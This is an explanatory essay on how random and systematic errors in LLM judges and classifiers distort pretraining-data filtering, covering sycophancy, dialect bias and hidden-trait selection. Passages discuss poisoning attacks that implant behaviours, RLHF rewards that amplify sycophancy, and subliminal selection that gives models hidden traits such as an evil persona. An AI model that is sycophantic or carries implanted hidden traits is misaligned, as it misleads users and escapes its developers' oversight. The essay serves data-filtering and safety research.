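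In the test closest to document scoring, also by Kim and colleagues, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because a mistake in the human rating would count as an error for both. If their errors did correlate at 0.65, averaging nine such judges would raise the quality gain from 1.24 only to about 1.35, instead of 1.66.

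### What random error still costs

Judge A's filter would shift quality by 1.24 with either 10 million or 10 billion documents, short of the 1.75 that a perfect judge would achieve. More data brings the shift in polish closer to zero, but the developer still cannot tell which high scores were deserved. More data therefore averages out the effect of random error on side features without reducing how much that error weakens the intended selection.

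The size of this loss depends on the bell curves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a stricter threshold raises average quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, the noise is independent of quality, and very large errors are rare enough. When large errors are more common, a stricter threshold can reduce the gain. Suppose a judge is otherwise perfect, but a software fault gives a random 1% of documents a higher score than any other document gets. Keeping the top 10% still raises average quality by 1.62 standard deviations. Keeping the top 2% raises it by only 1.33, because half the kept documents are there due to the fault. Keeping the top 1% doesn't raise it at all, because all of them are. Average polish doesn't change in any of these cases.

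When large errors also depend on the quality being scored, their frequency can be a poor predictor of the damage they do. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a family of such cases, in which the average true value of the selected items falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, as the threshold rises. In these cases, errors with a thinner tail, meaning fewer extreme values, do more harm at the same threshold.

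Experiments suggest that learned judges make errors other than independent bell-curve noise. Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a model's answers to score highly on the smaller ones. If the only errors had been independent bell-curve noise, the true reward would have kept rising along with the imitated reward, but it rose at first and later fell.

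### Why accuracy cannot separate the two judges

Judges A and B match on more than summary figures such as the average squared error. Because noise and polish follow the same bell curve and neither depends on quality, any pair of true quality and score is equally likely under both judges. Their rates of missed and wrongly removed documents are therefore identical at every threshold. A developer with a million perfect honesty labels could not tell the judges apart using only the labels and scores. The developer would also have to look at polish or have the judge rescore the documents. Rescoring is the weaker test because an error can repeat without following any pattern.

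Real classifiers can resemble judge B. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studied filters that learn to recognise documents resembling a high-quality reference set. One reference set, OpenOrca, had shorter texts than the web corpus, and the classifier trained on it appears to have scored documents higher for being short. The paper warns that the selected data can drift away from its target in this way even while benchmark results improve.

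A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. In reinforcement learning experiments on arithmetic, Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that wrongly accepted answers both above and below the correct number with one that did so on one side only. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer errors, but training with it made the model's performance collapse. With the two-sided verifier, performance levelled off below what accurate rewards would have achieved.

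### When a tilt stays the same and when it grows

The claim that training "amplifies" systematic error is misleading if it means that a larger corpus makes the error bigger. If the developer collects ten times as many documents and still keeps the top 10%, judge B shifts polish by the same 1.24. Only the chance variation around this figure shrinks, which makes the shift easier to distinguish from chance. The shift is about 40 times the typical chance shift with 1,000 kept documents and over 1,200 times with a million.

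Meng shows how much this can matter using surveys from the 2016 US presidential election. People who intended to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it, which gave a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Trump. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, that correlation makes the estimated vote share as inaccurate as one from a random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this bias and shrinks as answers are added, so a pollster who trusted it would become more confident in a wrong figure.

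A tilt that is large compared with the noise may still be harmless. If judge B gave polish a hundredth of the weight it gives quality, the shift would be about 0.018 standard deviations. That is nearly 20 times the typical chance shift with a million documents, but few readers would notice it in a model's writing.

Under judge B, stricter selection increases the shift toward polished documents. Polish rises by 0.56 when the filter keeps the top half of the corpus, by 1.24 when it keeps the top 10%, and by 1.88 when it keeps the top 1%. Quality rises by the same amounts, so a developer who tightens the filter to get more honest documents also gets more polished ones, to the same degree. Under judge A, the polish shift stays near zero at every threshold.

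How the trained model produces its output partly determines whether it preserves the tilt or adds to it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs that show either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the image to tell them apart. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that samples its answers in proportion to their probability will label two-thirds of new photographs "nurse", while a model that always gives the most likely answer will label all of them "nurse".

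These labels can then enter the next model's training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far the bias can drift over any number of such rounds, provided that each round of training adds no more than a fixed amount:

*total drift ≤ (m + k) ÷ m × the most that one round of training can add*

Here *m* is the number of new human-made examples in each round and *k* is the number made by the model. If the two are equal, the drift can be at most twice what one round adds. If nine in ten new examples come from the model, the drift can be at most ten times what one round adds. In the paper's experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, but much less when the models sampled their words than when they searched for the most probable text.

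Each round of filtering with the same judge adds to the tilt. Suppose a model trained on judge B's selection writes a new corpus with the higher average polish and the original spread. If the developer filters that corpus with B again, average polish rises by another 1.24. Under judge A, the chance shifts would partly cancel from round to round, adding up to only about 0.002 after four rounds.

Optimising text against a score has an effect similar to stricter filtering. The simplest method is to have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the answers vary in quality and polish as the documents do, the answer judge B scores highest will be 1.09 standard deviations more polished than average when there are 10 answers, and 1.77 when there are 100.

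Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a version of the selection-shift identity also holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers. In this version, training gives each answer a weight that rises steeply with its reward, instead of keeping or dropping it. They apply the result to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. If agreement is over-represented among the highly rewarded answers, optimisation makes it more common. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this bias changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

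More optimisation does not always increase the tilt, because the result of hard optimisation depends mostly on the few highest-reward answers, which may differ from the rest. The effect also depends on how much the original model's behaviour varies. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a given gap in rewards, the effect is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers in which the model already agrees with the false belief. It is therefore largest when the model agrees half the time and very small when the model almost never agrees.

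## What random error does to filtered data

In the comparison of two equally accurate judges, random error weakened the selection for honesty but did not affect polish. A developer who wants better text on average may be able to accept this. Weaker selection matters much more when the developer is filtering a corpus to stop a model from learning a particular subject.

### Random flips in a medical filter

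In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that know little medicine but stay good at everything else, including biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their classifier marks individual medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, so a farming article can lose a phrase about salmonella and keep the rest. Training leaves the marked tokens out of the loss, and a stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder.

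The filter's strength was measured by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had used about 7,000 times that amount. When whole documents were removed instead of tokens, the ratio was about 30.

The token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much this accuracy mattered, Rathi and Radford flipped its labels at random, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. They then trained a series of models at each noise level, with up to 521 million parameters. If *e* is the original error rate and *r* the probability of a flip, then:

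*new error rate = e + r × (1 − 2e)*

The factor is below 1 because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. If the error rate starts at 11%, flipping 5% of the labels at random raises it to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

Even small increases in the error rate above the 11% baseline made the filter much less effective, but at high error rates further noise made little difference. The flips did not depend on the text, so this damage came from purely random error.

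The experiment shows that random filtering errors can do harm even in a large corpus. It doesn't show that random error is worse than systematic error, because Rathi and Radford did not add an equal amount of systematic error for comparison. The 11% baseline also isn't random. The reference labels came from internal features of another language model, Gemma 2 9B, and Rathi and Radford describe them as noisy in systematic ways.

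### Why missed documents do not cancel out

Random errors that let in polished stories balance those that let in plain ones, but errors don't cancel out this way when a filter is meant to keep knowledge out of a model. If the filter lets through instructions for making a toxin and also discards a harmless cookery page, the model can still learn how to make the toxin.

Suppose that 1% of the 10 million documents about AI systems, or 100,000, explain in practical detail how an AI could evade its monitors, and the developer wants to remove them all. Rathi and Radford mention information about monitoring as something developers might filter. If the filter misses 10% of these documents at random, 10,000 stay in the training set. In a corpus ten times as large, 100,000 stay. Unwanted documents make up about 0.1% of the remaining documents in both cases, but the model trained on the larger corpus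 has ten times as many of them to learn from.

This arithmetic probably also explains why a little noise did so much harm to the medical filter. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 10% doubles the unwanted text that reaches the model, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds only about 6%.

If the filter wrongly removes 5% of the other 9.9 million documents, the developer loses 495,000 good ones. The filter also removes 90,000 unwanted documents, so only about 15% of what it discards is unwanted. This happens when unwanted material is rare, even if the classifier is right about most documents of both kinds.

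Different filters can remove very different amounts of data. For one model released with *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project on filtering out hazardous knowledge, a filter that used only a list of blocked terms removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. A filter with several stages removed 0.94%. The two filters therefore disagreed about at least 7% of the documents.

### Trading misses for wrong removals

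Rathi and Radford's remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold until it catches nearly all the unwanted text, even though it will also discard much good text. For example, a judge might score each document from 0 to 10 for how much it explains about evading monitors. The unwanted documents should score 8 and the others 4, but each score has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point.

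| Remove documents scoring at least | Unwanted documents missed | Good documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15,900 | 13,400 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 225,000 |
| 5 | 135 | 1,570,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6 removes 13,600 more unwanted documents, along with about 212,000 good ones. The next step down removes only about 2,100 more unwanted documents, along with over 1.3 million more good ones.

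Rathi and Radford tested the remedy by varying the threshold of their best classifier and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. At any model size, stricter filtering made the models worse at everything. But as the models grew, those trained on strictly filtered text came closer to the desired combination of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge. They reason that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and that a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains.

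They did not try lowering the threshold for the randomly flipped labels, and it would not have worked. If 5% of the "medical" labels are flipped at random to "non-medical" after the classifier has decided, those tokens stay in the training set at any threshold. A lower threshold helps only when the unwanted text still tends to score higher than the rest, as it does in the table.

### When the share matters and when the count does

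The 10,000 missed documents make up about 0.1% of the training set, but how much they matter depends on what the model can learn from them.

For ordinary quality filtering, even a large share of bad text may be tolerable. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. Among models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, those trained on the unfiltered sample did best. Adding strings of random letters to the data did little lasting harm to large models, and adding documents with their words shuffled even improved the 330-million-parameter model. In this setting, a bad document that the filter misses does very little harm to a large model, whereas wrongly removing a document takes away text the model could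 have used.

Junk of this kind teaches a model nothing harmful. But a model that is good at extracting information from messy text will also learn from a well-written, informative page on how to culture a pathogen. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

The number of harmful documents that a filter misses sometimes seems to matter more than their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents can implant a behaviour in a model, whatever the size of the corpus. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, conclude from this that larger models need more accurate classifiers to get the same protection. But attackers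 design their documents to have an effect, so a few thousand ordinary pages that a filter misses may have less effect.

There is also evidence that the share matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily only when the share passed 30%. Their explanation is that a small model has limited capacity, and it reduces its overall loss more by learning common patterns in web text than by memorising rare facts.

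The critical share falls as models grow, so testing a filter on a small model can be misleading. The small model may lack the capacity to learn the documents the filter missed, while the full-sized model learns them. In the medical experiments so far, filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse once models are capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through.

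Whether the share or the number of missed documents matters more therefore depends on the filter's aim. If a developer wants AI characters to behave honestly in most of what the model reads, a few thousand missed thrillers among nearly 10 million documents probably change little, and the share is a reasonable guide. If the developer wants the model not to know a specific method of forging logs, the number matters more, because a handful of clear explanations might be enough to teach the method.

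### When one group has noisier scores

A strict filter will favour long documents even if the judge's only fault is that it scores them less consistently than short ones. Suppose half the stories in a corpus are short and half are long. Honesty follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors average zero in both. But the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for short stories and 1.5 for long ones. If the developer keeps the 10% of stories with the highest scores, about 76% of those kept will be long.

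Extreme scores are more common when the noise is greater. The scores of the long stories have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1.5²), or 1.80, against 1.12 for the short ones. The threshold for the top 10% is about 1.86, and 15.2% of long stories score above it, compared with only 4.8% of short ones. The documents kept for training therefore include about three times as many long stories as short ones. A developer who checked only whether the judge overrates long stories on average would find nothing wrong.

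Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, prove the general result for choices such as hiring and college admissions. The group with noisier scores is over-represented when the selector accepts fewer than half the candidates, and under-represented when the selector accepts more than half, because noise also produces a larger number of very low scores. A developer who drops only the lowest-scoring 10% of the stories would therefore remove mostly long ones, and long stories would make up about 47% of the remaining corpus.

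They also prove that taking the same fraction of each group raises the average quality of the selection. An even better rule takes the noise into account by moving each score towards the average, and moving the noisier scores further. In the example, a score 2 points above average suggests a true quality of 1.6 for a short story but only 0.6 for a long one. Here is how the three rules compare when each keeps 10% of the documents:

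| Rule | Long stories among those kept | Average honesty of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all scores | 76% | 1.10 |
| Top 10% of each group | 50% | 1.27 |
| Highest expected honesty, given the noise | 24% | 1.33 |

The last rule is the most accurate, but it also changes the mixture, in favour of short stories. A developer who wants to keep the original balance has to use the second rule.

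Judges seem to be less reliable on some kinds of text. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares LLMs' verdicts in English with those in other languages. Agreement tended to be higher for European languages than for languages with less training text, such as Telugu. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts in Telugu and English had a Cohen's kappa of 0.002, so they agreed about as often as expected by chance. If such errors average zero, a strict filter will keep too much Telugu. If the judge also underrates Telugu, the two effects will work against each other, and neither will be evident from the final share of Telugu text.

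### Noisy labels and the distilled classifier

When a distilled classifier scores the corpus, the judge's random errors affect most documents only through the labels from which the classifier learned.

Training averages out some of this noise. As with a verifier's rewards, occasional random flips narrow the gap between good and bad documents without reversing it, so the classifier can still learn which patterns indicate honesty. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls this immunity to noise. Its error bounds imply that with 20% of labels flipped, a classifier needs nearly three times as many labels to reach the same precision.

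When the chance of a wrong label depends on the text, some of the classifier's error can remain however many labels it gets. The remaining error is roughly the share of texts for which the most likely label is wrong or the labels carry almost no information about the right answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring the noise during training is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. Better labels or outside information would therefore improve such a classifier more than a better training method would.

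Experiments with real labels fit this account. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) reports that networks trained on photographs with human labeling mistakes did up to 6% worse than networks trained with artificial mistakes. The artificial mistakes confused each category with the others at the same rates as the human mistakes, but ignored what was in each picture. The human mistakes depended on the picture, so the networks could learn them as patterns.

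*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) compares small text classifiers trained on correct labels with ones trained on labels from two Qwen models. The difference was negligible for film reviews. For sorting products into categories, accuracy was 96% with correct labels, 93% with the larger Qwen model's labels and 66% with the smaller one's. Classifiers trained on LLM labels also stopped improving sooner as the training set grew. On the harder tasks, both the LLM and the classifier did poorly on the rarer categories.

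Even if a judge made only random errors, the classifier trained on its labels would make systematic ones. The classifier computes each score from the text alone, so it repeats its errors on similar text. Suppose the judge scores 100,000 of the 10 million documents with random errors of 2 points, and 40 of those documents are submarine stories. By chance, the average error on the 40 will typically be about 0.3 points. A classifier that learns to recognise submarine stories may apply that error to all 4,000 of them in the corpus. If the judge had scored all 4,000, the average error would typically have been only 0.03 points.

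Random differences between training runs can become systematic error in the same way. Lu and Smith trained each classifier five times. On a task that involved identifying political positions, the five classifiers trained on correct labels all agreed on 82% of the texts, while the five trained on labels from the larger Qwen model all agreed on only 30%. A developer normally trains one classifier and applies it to every document, so the quirks of that training run affect all similar documents.

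Whether a classifier can do better than its labels may depend on what it classifies. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and then used those labels to train a stronger classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at judging single tokens, but consistently worse at judging whole documents. The weak labels contained systematic errors, so the token classifier must not have reproduced all of them.

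One possible reason for the difference is the number of examples. Each document supplies one document label but hundreds of token labels, and the same words recur in many contexts, so wrong token labels have more chances to cancel out. Rathi and Radford also tried giving every token the label of its whole document. Many of those labels were wrong, since about half the tokens in a typical document flagged as medical are not medical. The token classifier trained on them was only slightly worse than one trained on token-by-token labels.

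The honesty scores in the running example apply to whole documents, which is the less favourable case. Medicine is also easier to locate in a text than honesty. A phrase such as "insert the catheter" is medical wherever it appears, but whether an AI character is lying may depend on a fact revealed 20 pages later.

### Training methods that tolerate missed documents

Shilov and colleagues address missed labels with a training method called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on a document labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part. For text known to be acceptable, the developers switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change the whole network. After training, the developers set the reserved part to zero, which should delete what it learned.

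The method can handle missed documents because the reserved part becomes specialised early in training. A missed document then mostly changes that part too, since it already helps to predict such text. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each part of a trained model.

They tested masking on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and deliberately leaving some of it unlabelled. The model's Spanish improved quickly when ordinary filtering missed even a small fraction of the Spanish text, but much more slowly with masking. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The resulting model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of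 the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

A second test used labels from an ordinary topic classifier to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Masking suppressed biology more than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge. It even compared well with a filter that also dropped all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

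These models were tiny by current standards, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from harmless biology. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with the same general approach on larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Those experiments start from pretrained models, so it's still unclear how well masking would work on a full web corpus.

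In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) kept the filter and added a step that uses the discarded documents. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a batch of the text that the classifier rated most medical. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge. With filtering alone, a model of about 1 billion parameters matched an unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens. With the added step, it took about 2.1 million, and general performance hardly changed. They did not vary the classifier's accuracy, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from counteracting documents the filter missed.

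Both methods use the documents that a classifier catches to limit what the model learns from those it misses. They should work best when the misses are random, because the missed documents then resemble the caught ones. In the Wikipedia test, much of the unlabelled biology was probably in medical and environmental articles, which share a lot with the labelled ones. If a classifier missed every work of fiction, or every document in a particular language, the model would have no labelled examples of that kind, and the reserved part might not absorb what the model learns from the missed documents.

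## What systematic error does to filtered data

Random flips made the medical filter miss more text, but the extra misses were spread evenly across every kind of medical writing. When a judge's errors depend on a feature of the text, the filter keeps too much or too little text with that feature, and the model trains on an unintended mixture.

### Judges that lean one way

Some of these errors come from the judge's training, since developers now train chat models to have a particular character. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models with different trained characters gave different scores to identical stories, but favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. The weak favouritism is mildly reassuring for a developer whose corpus contains many AI-written stories, but if a judge's taste applies to every author,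 the errors it causes still recur across the corpus. If a judge with a warm, tactful character underrates blunt AI characters, a filter based on its honesty scores will drop many stories about blunt but truthful AIs.

More generally, *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) reports that LLM judges disagree with one another even though each is consistent with itself.

Longer criteria can also make a judge more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI response that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the response against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the rule. Nearly all such inconsistencies were in the lenient direction,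 and every model tested became more inconsistent as the set of rules grew. A developer who tests each rule separately and then filters with all of them in one prompt will probably miss more violations than the tests suggested.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* showed that small changes to a text's surface can change a judge's verdict, and it also measured the direction of those changes. One of its test questions describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked stamina. A model's written answer either picks one employee or declines to choose, and the judge decides which employee, if any, the answer supports. The study counts a verdict of "neither" as neutral and any other verdict as a finding of bias.

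The researchers added typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation to 3,822 such answers, then compared each judge's new verdicts with its verdicts on the clean text. These are the results with typos in about a quarter of the words, a level they consider close to real user writing:

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
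| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts to biased ones and almost never did the reverse, so the share of answers it considered biased rose from about 45% to 51%. It also sometimes switched its verdict from one person to the other, which the table does not count. GPT-5.4 made similar enough numbers of changes in each direction that chance could explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the judge has to read the whole answer to call it neutral, while a single legible fragment can be enough for it to call the answer biased.

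With all three kinds of edit combined, Llama's verdicts switched towards bias more often than away from it on 41 of the 42 question templates and tied on the other, so a few odd questions don't explain the pattern. Across the four judges, the combined edits produced 102 new findings of bias in answers about religion and 101 in answers about disability, but only 39 in answers about gender. Particles from other varieties of English, such as the Singaporean "lah" and the Indian "yaar", affected Llama's verdicts about as much as "lol" did.

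A developer who used Llama to remove biased text would therefore discard too much informal writing, particularly about religion and disability. The size of the effect on real web pages is less certain, because the study used artificial typos in model-written answers and did not check whether the judges' original verdicts were correct.

### Dialects and minorities in filtered corpora

Filters had similar faults before LLM judges existed. Toxicity classifiers learn from human labels, and annotators tend to rate text with features of African American English as more toxic. Earlier research reviewed in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* found that classifiers flagged text in this dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other text.

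In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a web corpus whose makers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. They estimated that this rule removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in White-aligned English. It also removed many inoffensive pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Rerunning the filter would not have revealed these errors, because a word list treats a given page the same way every time.

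The effects carried over to trained models. Two other papers from 2021, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by Albert Xu and colleagues and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Johannes Welbl and colleagues, tested several ways of making models less toxic, including filtering the training text. Both teams found the resulting models were worse at predicting African American English and text about minority groups.

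Quality filters can favour some social groups in the same way. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. They report that it gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match factual reliability or literary acclaim. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists the loss of good text in dialect and colloquial language as a known risk of classifier-based filtering.

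Newer filters have not removed the problem. In 2025, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the remaining text.

The selection shift can be small even when a filter removes much of a rare kind of text. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and a filter removes 42% of the documents in that dialect and 6% of the rest. The dialect's share falls to about 0.06%, a shift of only 0.04 percentage points. A developer looking at corpus averages would hardly notice, but the model would train on 42% fewer examples of how those speakers write.

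### A style that passes for educational value

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether classifiers for educational value respond to presentation. They had an LLM rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the format. They then scored both versions of each document with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two Nvidia classifiers.

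On the scale from 0 to 5, rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with the other two. Between 5% and 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, went from below the usual threshold of 3 to above it. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers checked with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Part of the increase may reflect real improvement, since a rewrite can also make a muddled page clearer, and the rewriting model may not always have followed its instructions.

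The average change in score was a poor guide to how each filter behaved at a strict threshold. FineWeb-Edu's classifier showed the smallest average rise of the three, but at a threshold of 4 it let through the largest share of rewritten documents, about 1%. Score changes affect what a filter keeps only near its threshold, so a developer checking for a style preference needs to look there.

To find the source of the error, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked the kind of labels these classifiers learn from. Three students scored each of 100 documents using the same criteria as the LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B. On average, their scores were 0.77 points lower than the judge's. The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from the judge. However, they had chosen documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap over the whole corpus could be smaller. The average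 gap also combines a constant offset with any extra points the judge gives encyclopedic prose.

### A score that helps without measuring quality

A consistent error can also improve a model, at least on the tests its developers use. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows this for filters that learn from a reference set instead of a judge's scores. Developers generally assume that such a filter finds web pages resembling the reference set.

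The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the selected pages had become more like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference texts. With most reference sets, the models' predictions improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

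The reason lies in the score itself. A perfect classifier of this kind, trained on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, would give each type of document the following score:

*score = frequency in the reference set ÷ (frequency in the reference set + frequency on the web)*

Suppose explanatory articles make up 30% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while worked exam questions make up 5% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web. The articles score 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and the exam questions score 5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.91. A strict filter would therefore choose the exam questions first, although the reference set contains six times as many articles. The score favours documents unlike the ordinary web, and those happened to suit the benchmark.

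This tilt made the filtered data more useful for training than the reference set, which was supposed to be the ideal. The researchers used one filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. They then used that set as the reference for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of the second filter's selection scored 53.8%.

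They also tested whether the score ranks documents meaningfully by quality. In their view, training on cleaner text should sometimes improve a model's predictions even on dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This happened when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, but not with the bands of text that the filter had ranked from best to worst. They conclude that the score mostly reflects similarity of style and subject.

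The preference for unusual documents helps a developer who wants a model that answers science questions, but it is a systematic error if the score is meant to measure good writing. Relying on this preference is also risky, because one reference set, made of mathematical pages, produced worse science results once the filter became too strict. An honesty filter has no comparable benchmark to show whether an accidental preference helped.

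### How a tilt too weak to see becomes a trait

A careful reader could notice that a filtered corpus contains too many encyclopedia articles. But a model can also learn biases that are too faint to notice in any single document. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a method called logit-linear selection.

The method works on preference data, in which each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The researchers choose a trait and write it as a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "you really love owls". They then measure how much this instruction strengthens a model's own preference for the preferred answer:

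*score = ln(P⁺ ÷ P⁻ with the system prompt) − ln(P⁺ ÷ P⁻ without it)*

Here P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take two answers to a question about tax returns, neither of which mentions animals. The model gives the preferred answer 2.7 times the probability of the rejected one without the system prompt, and 3 times with it. The score is ln(3) − ln(2.7), or about 0.1, so the example leans very slightly towards loving owls. The researchers score the whole dataset, keep the examples with the highest scores, and train a model on them without the system prompt.

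Their explanation represents each training example as an arrow in a space of roughly 10,000 dimensions, and a trait as one direction in that space. An example's score is then approximately how far its arrow extends in the trait's direction. For a preference pair, the arrow is the difference between the arrows for its two answers.

A simplified calculation shows how such small leanings add up. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, each with an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, an arrow typically extends only 0.01 forwards or backwards along any given direction. If a developer picks 10,000 examples at random and adds their arrows, the sum is about 100 long but typically extends only about 1 along the trait's direction.

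If the developer instead keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring examples, each arrow extends about 0.0175 towards the trait on average. That is less than 2% of its length, so a reader would see nothing unusual in any one example. But the trait is now the main thing the examples have in common. Added together, the arrows extend 175 towards the trait, while everything else about the examples adds up to only about 100 because it points in different directions and mostly cancels.

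The experiments support the general idea, although real examples don't point in random directions. The researchers removed examples directly related to the chosen trait, then trained models on a selected subset of the rest. The models mentioned a particular animal more often, replied in another language although the selected examples were all in English, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. In separate experiments with the same method, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* recovered prompts describing the hidden trait from the selected data, using randomly chosen data as a control.

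The effect also appeared when one model selected the examples and a different kind of model learned from them. In an earlier version of this effect, a model with a hidden preference wrote number sequences, and another model picked up the preference by training on them. Anthropic found that this earlier version did not work reliably between models with different starting points. The preference data seems to contain leanings that many models share, so a developer cannot avoid the problem just by using one model as judge and training another.

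These results show what selection can do, but not how often a filter does it by accident. Aden-Ali and colleagues ranked every example by its leaning towards a trait they had already chosen. An honesty judge ranks documents mainly by honesty, so any hidden trait would influence its choices much less. If its scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with an example's leaning towards the trait, then in the same simplified picture, keeping the top 10,000 of 100,000 would give a sum of about 9 in the trait's direction, against about 100 for everything else. Keeping a million out of 10 million would give about 880 and 1,000, because the leaning per document would be the same but the random directions would cancel more completely.

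Garg found that a judge's character affected its scores for stories, which gives some reason to think that such correlations exist. This finding does not show that a model trained on the selected stories would acquire the judge's character.

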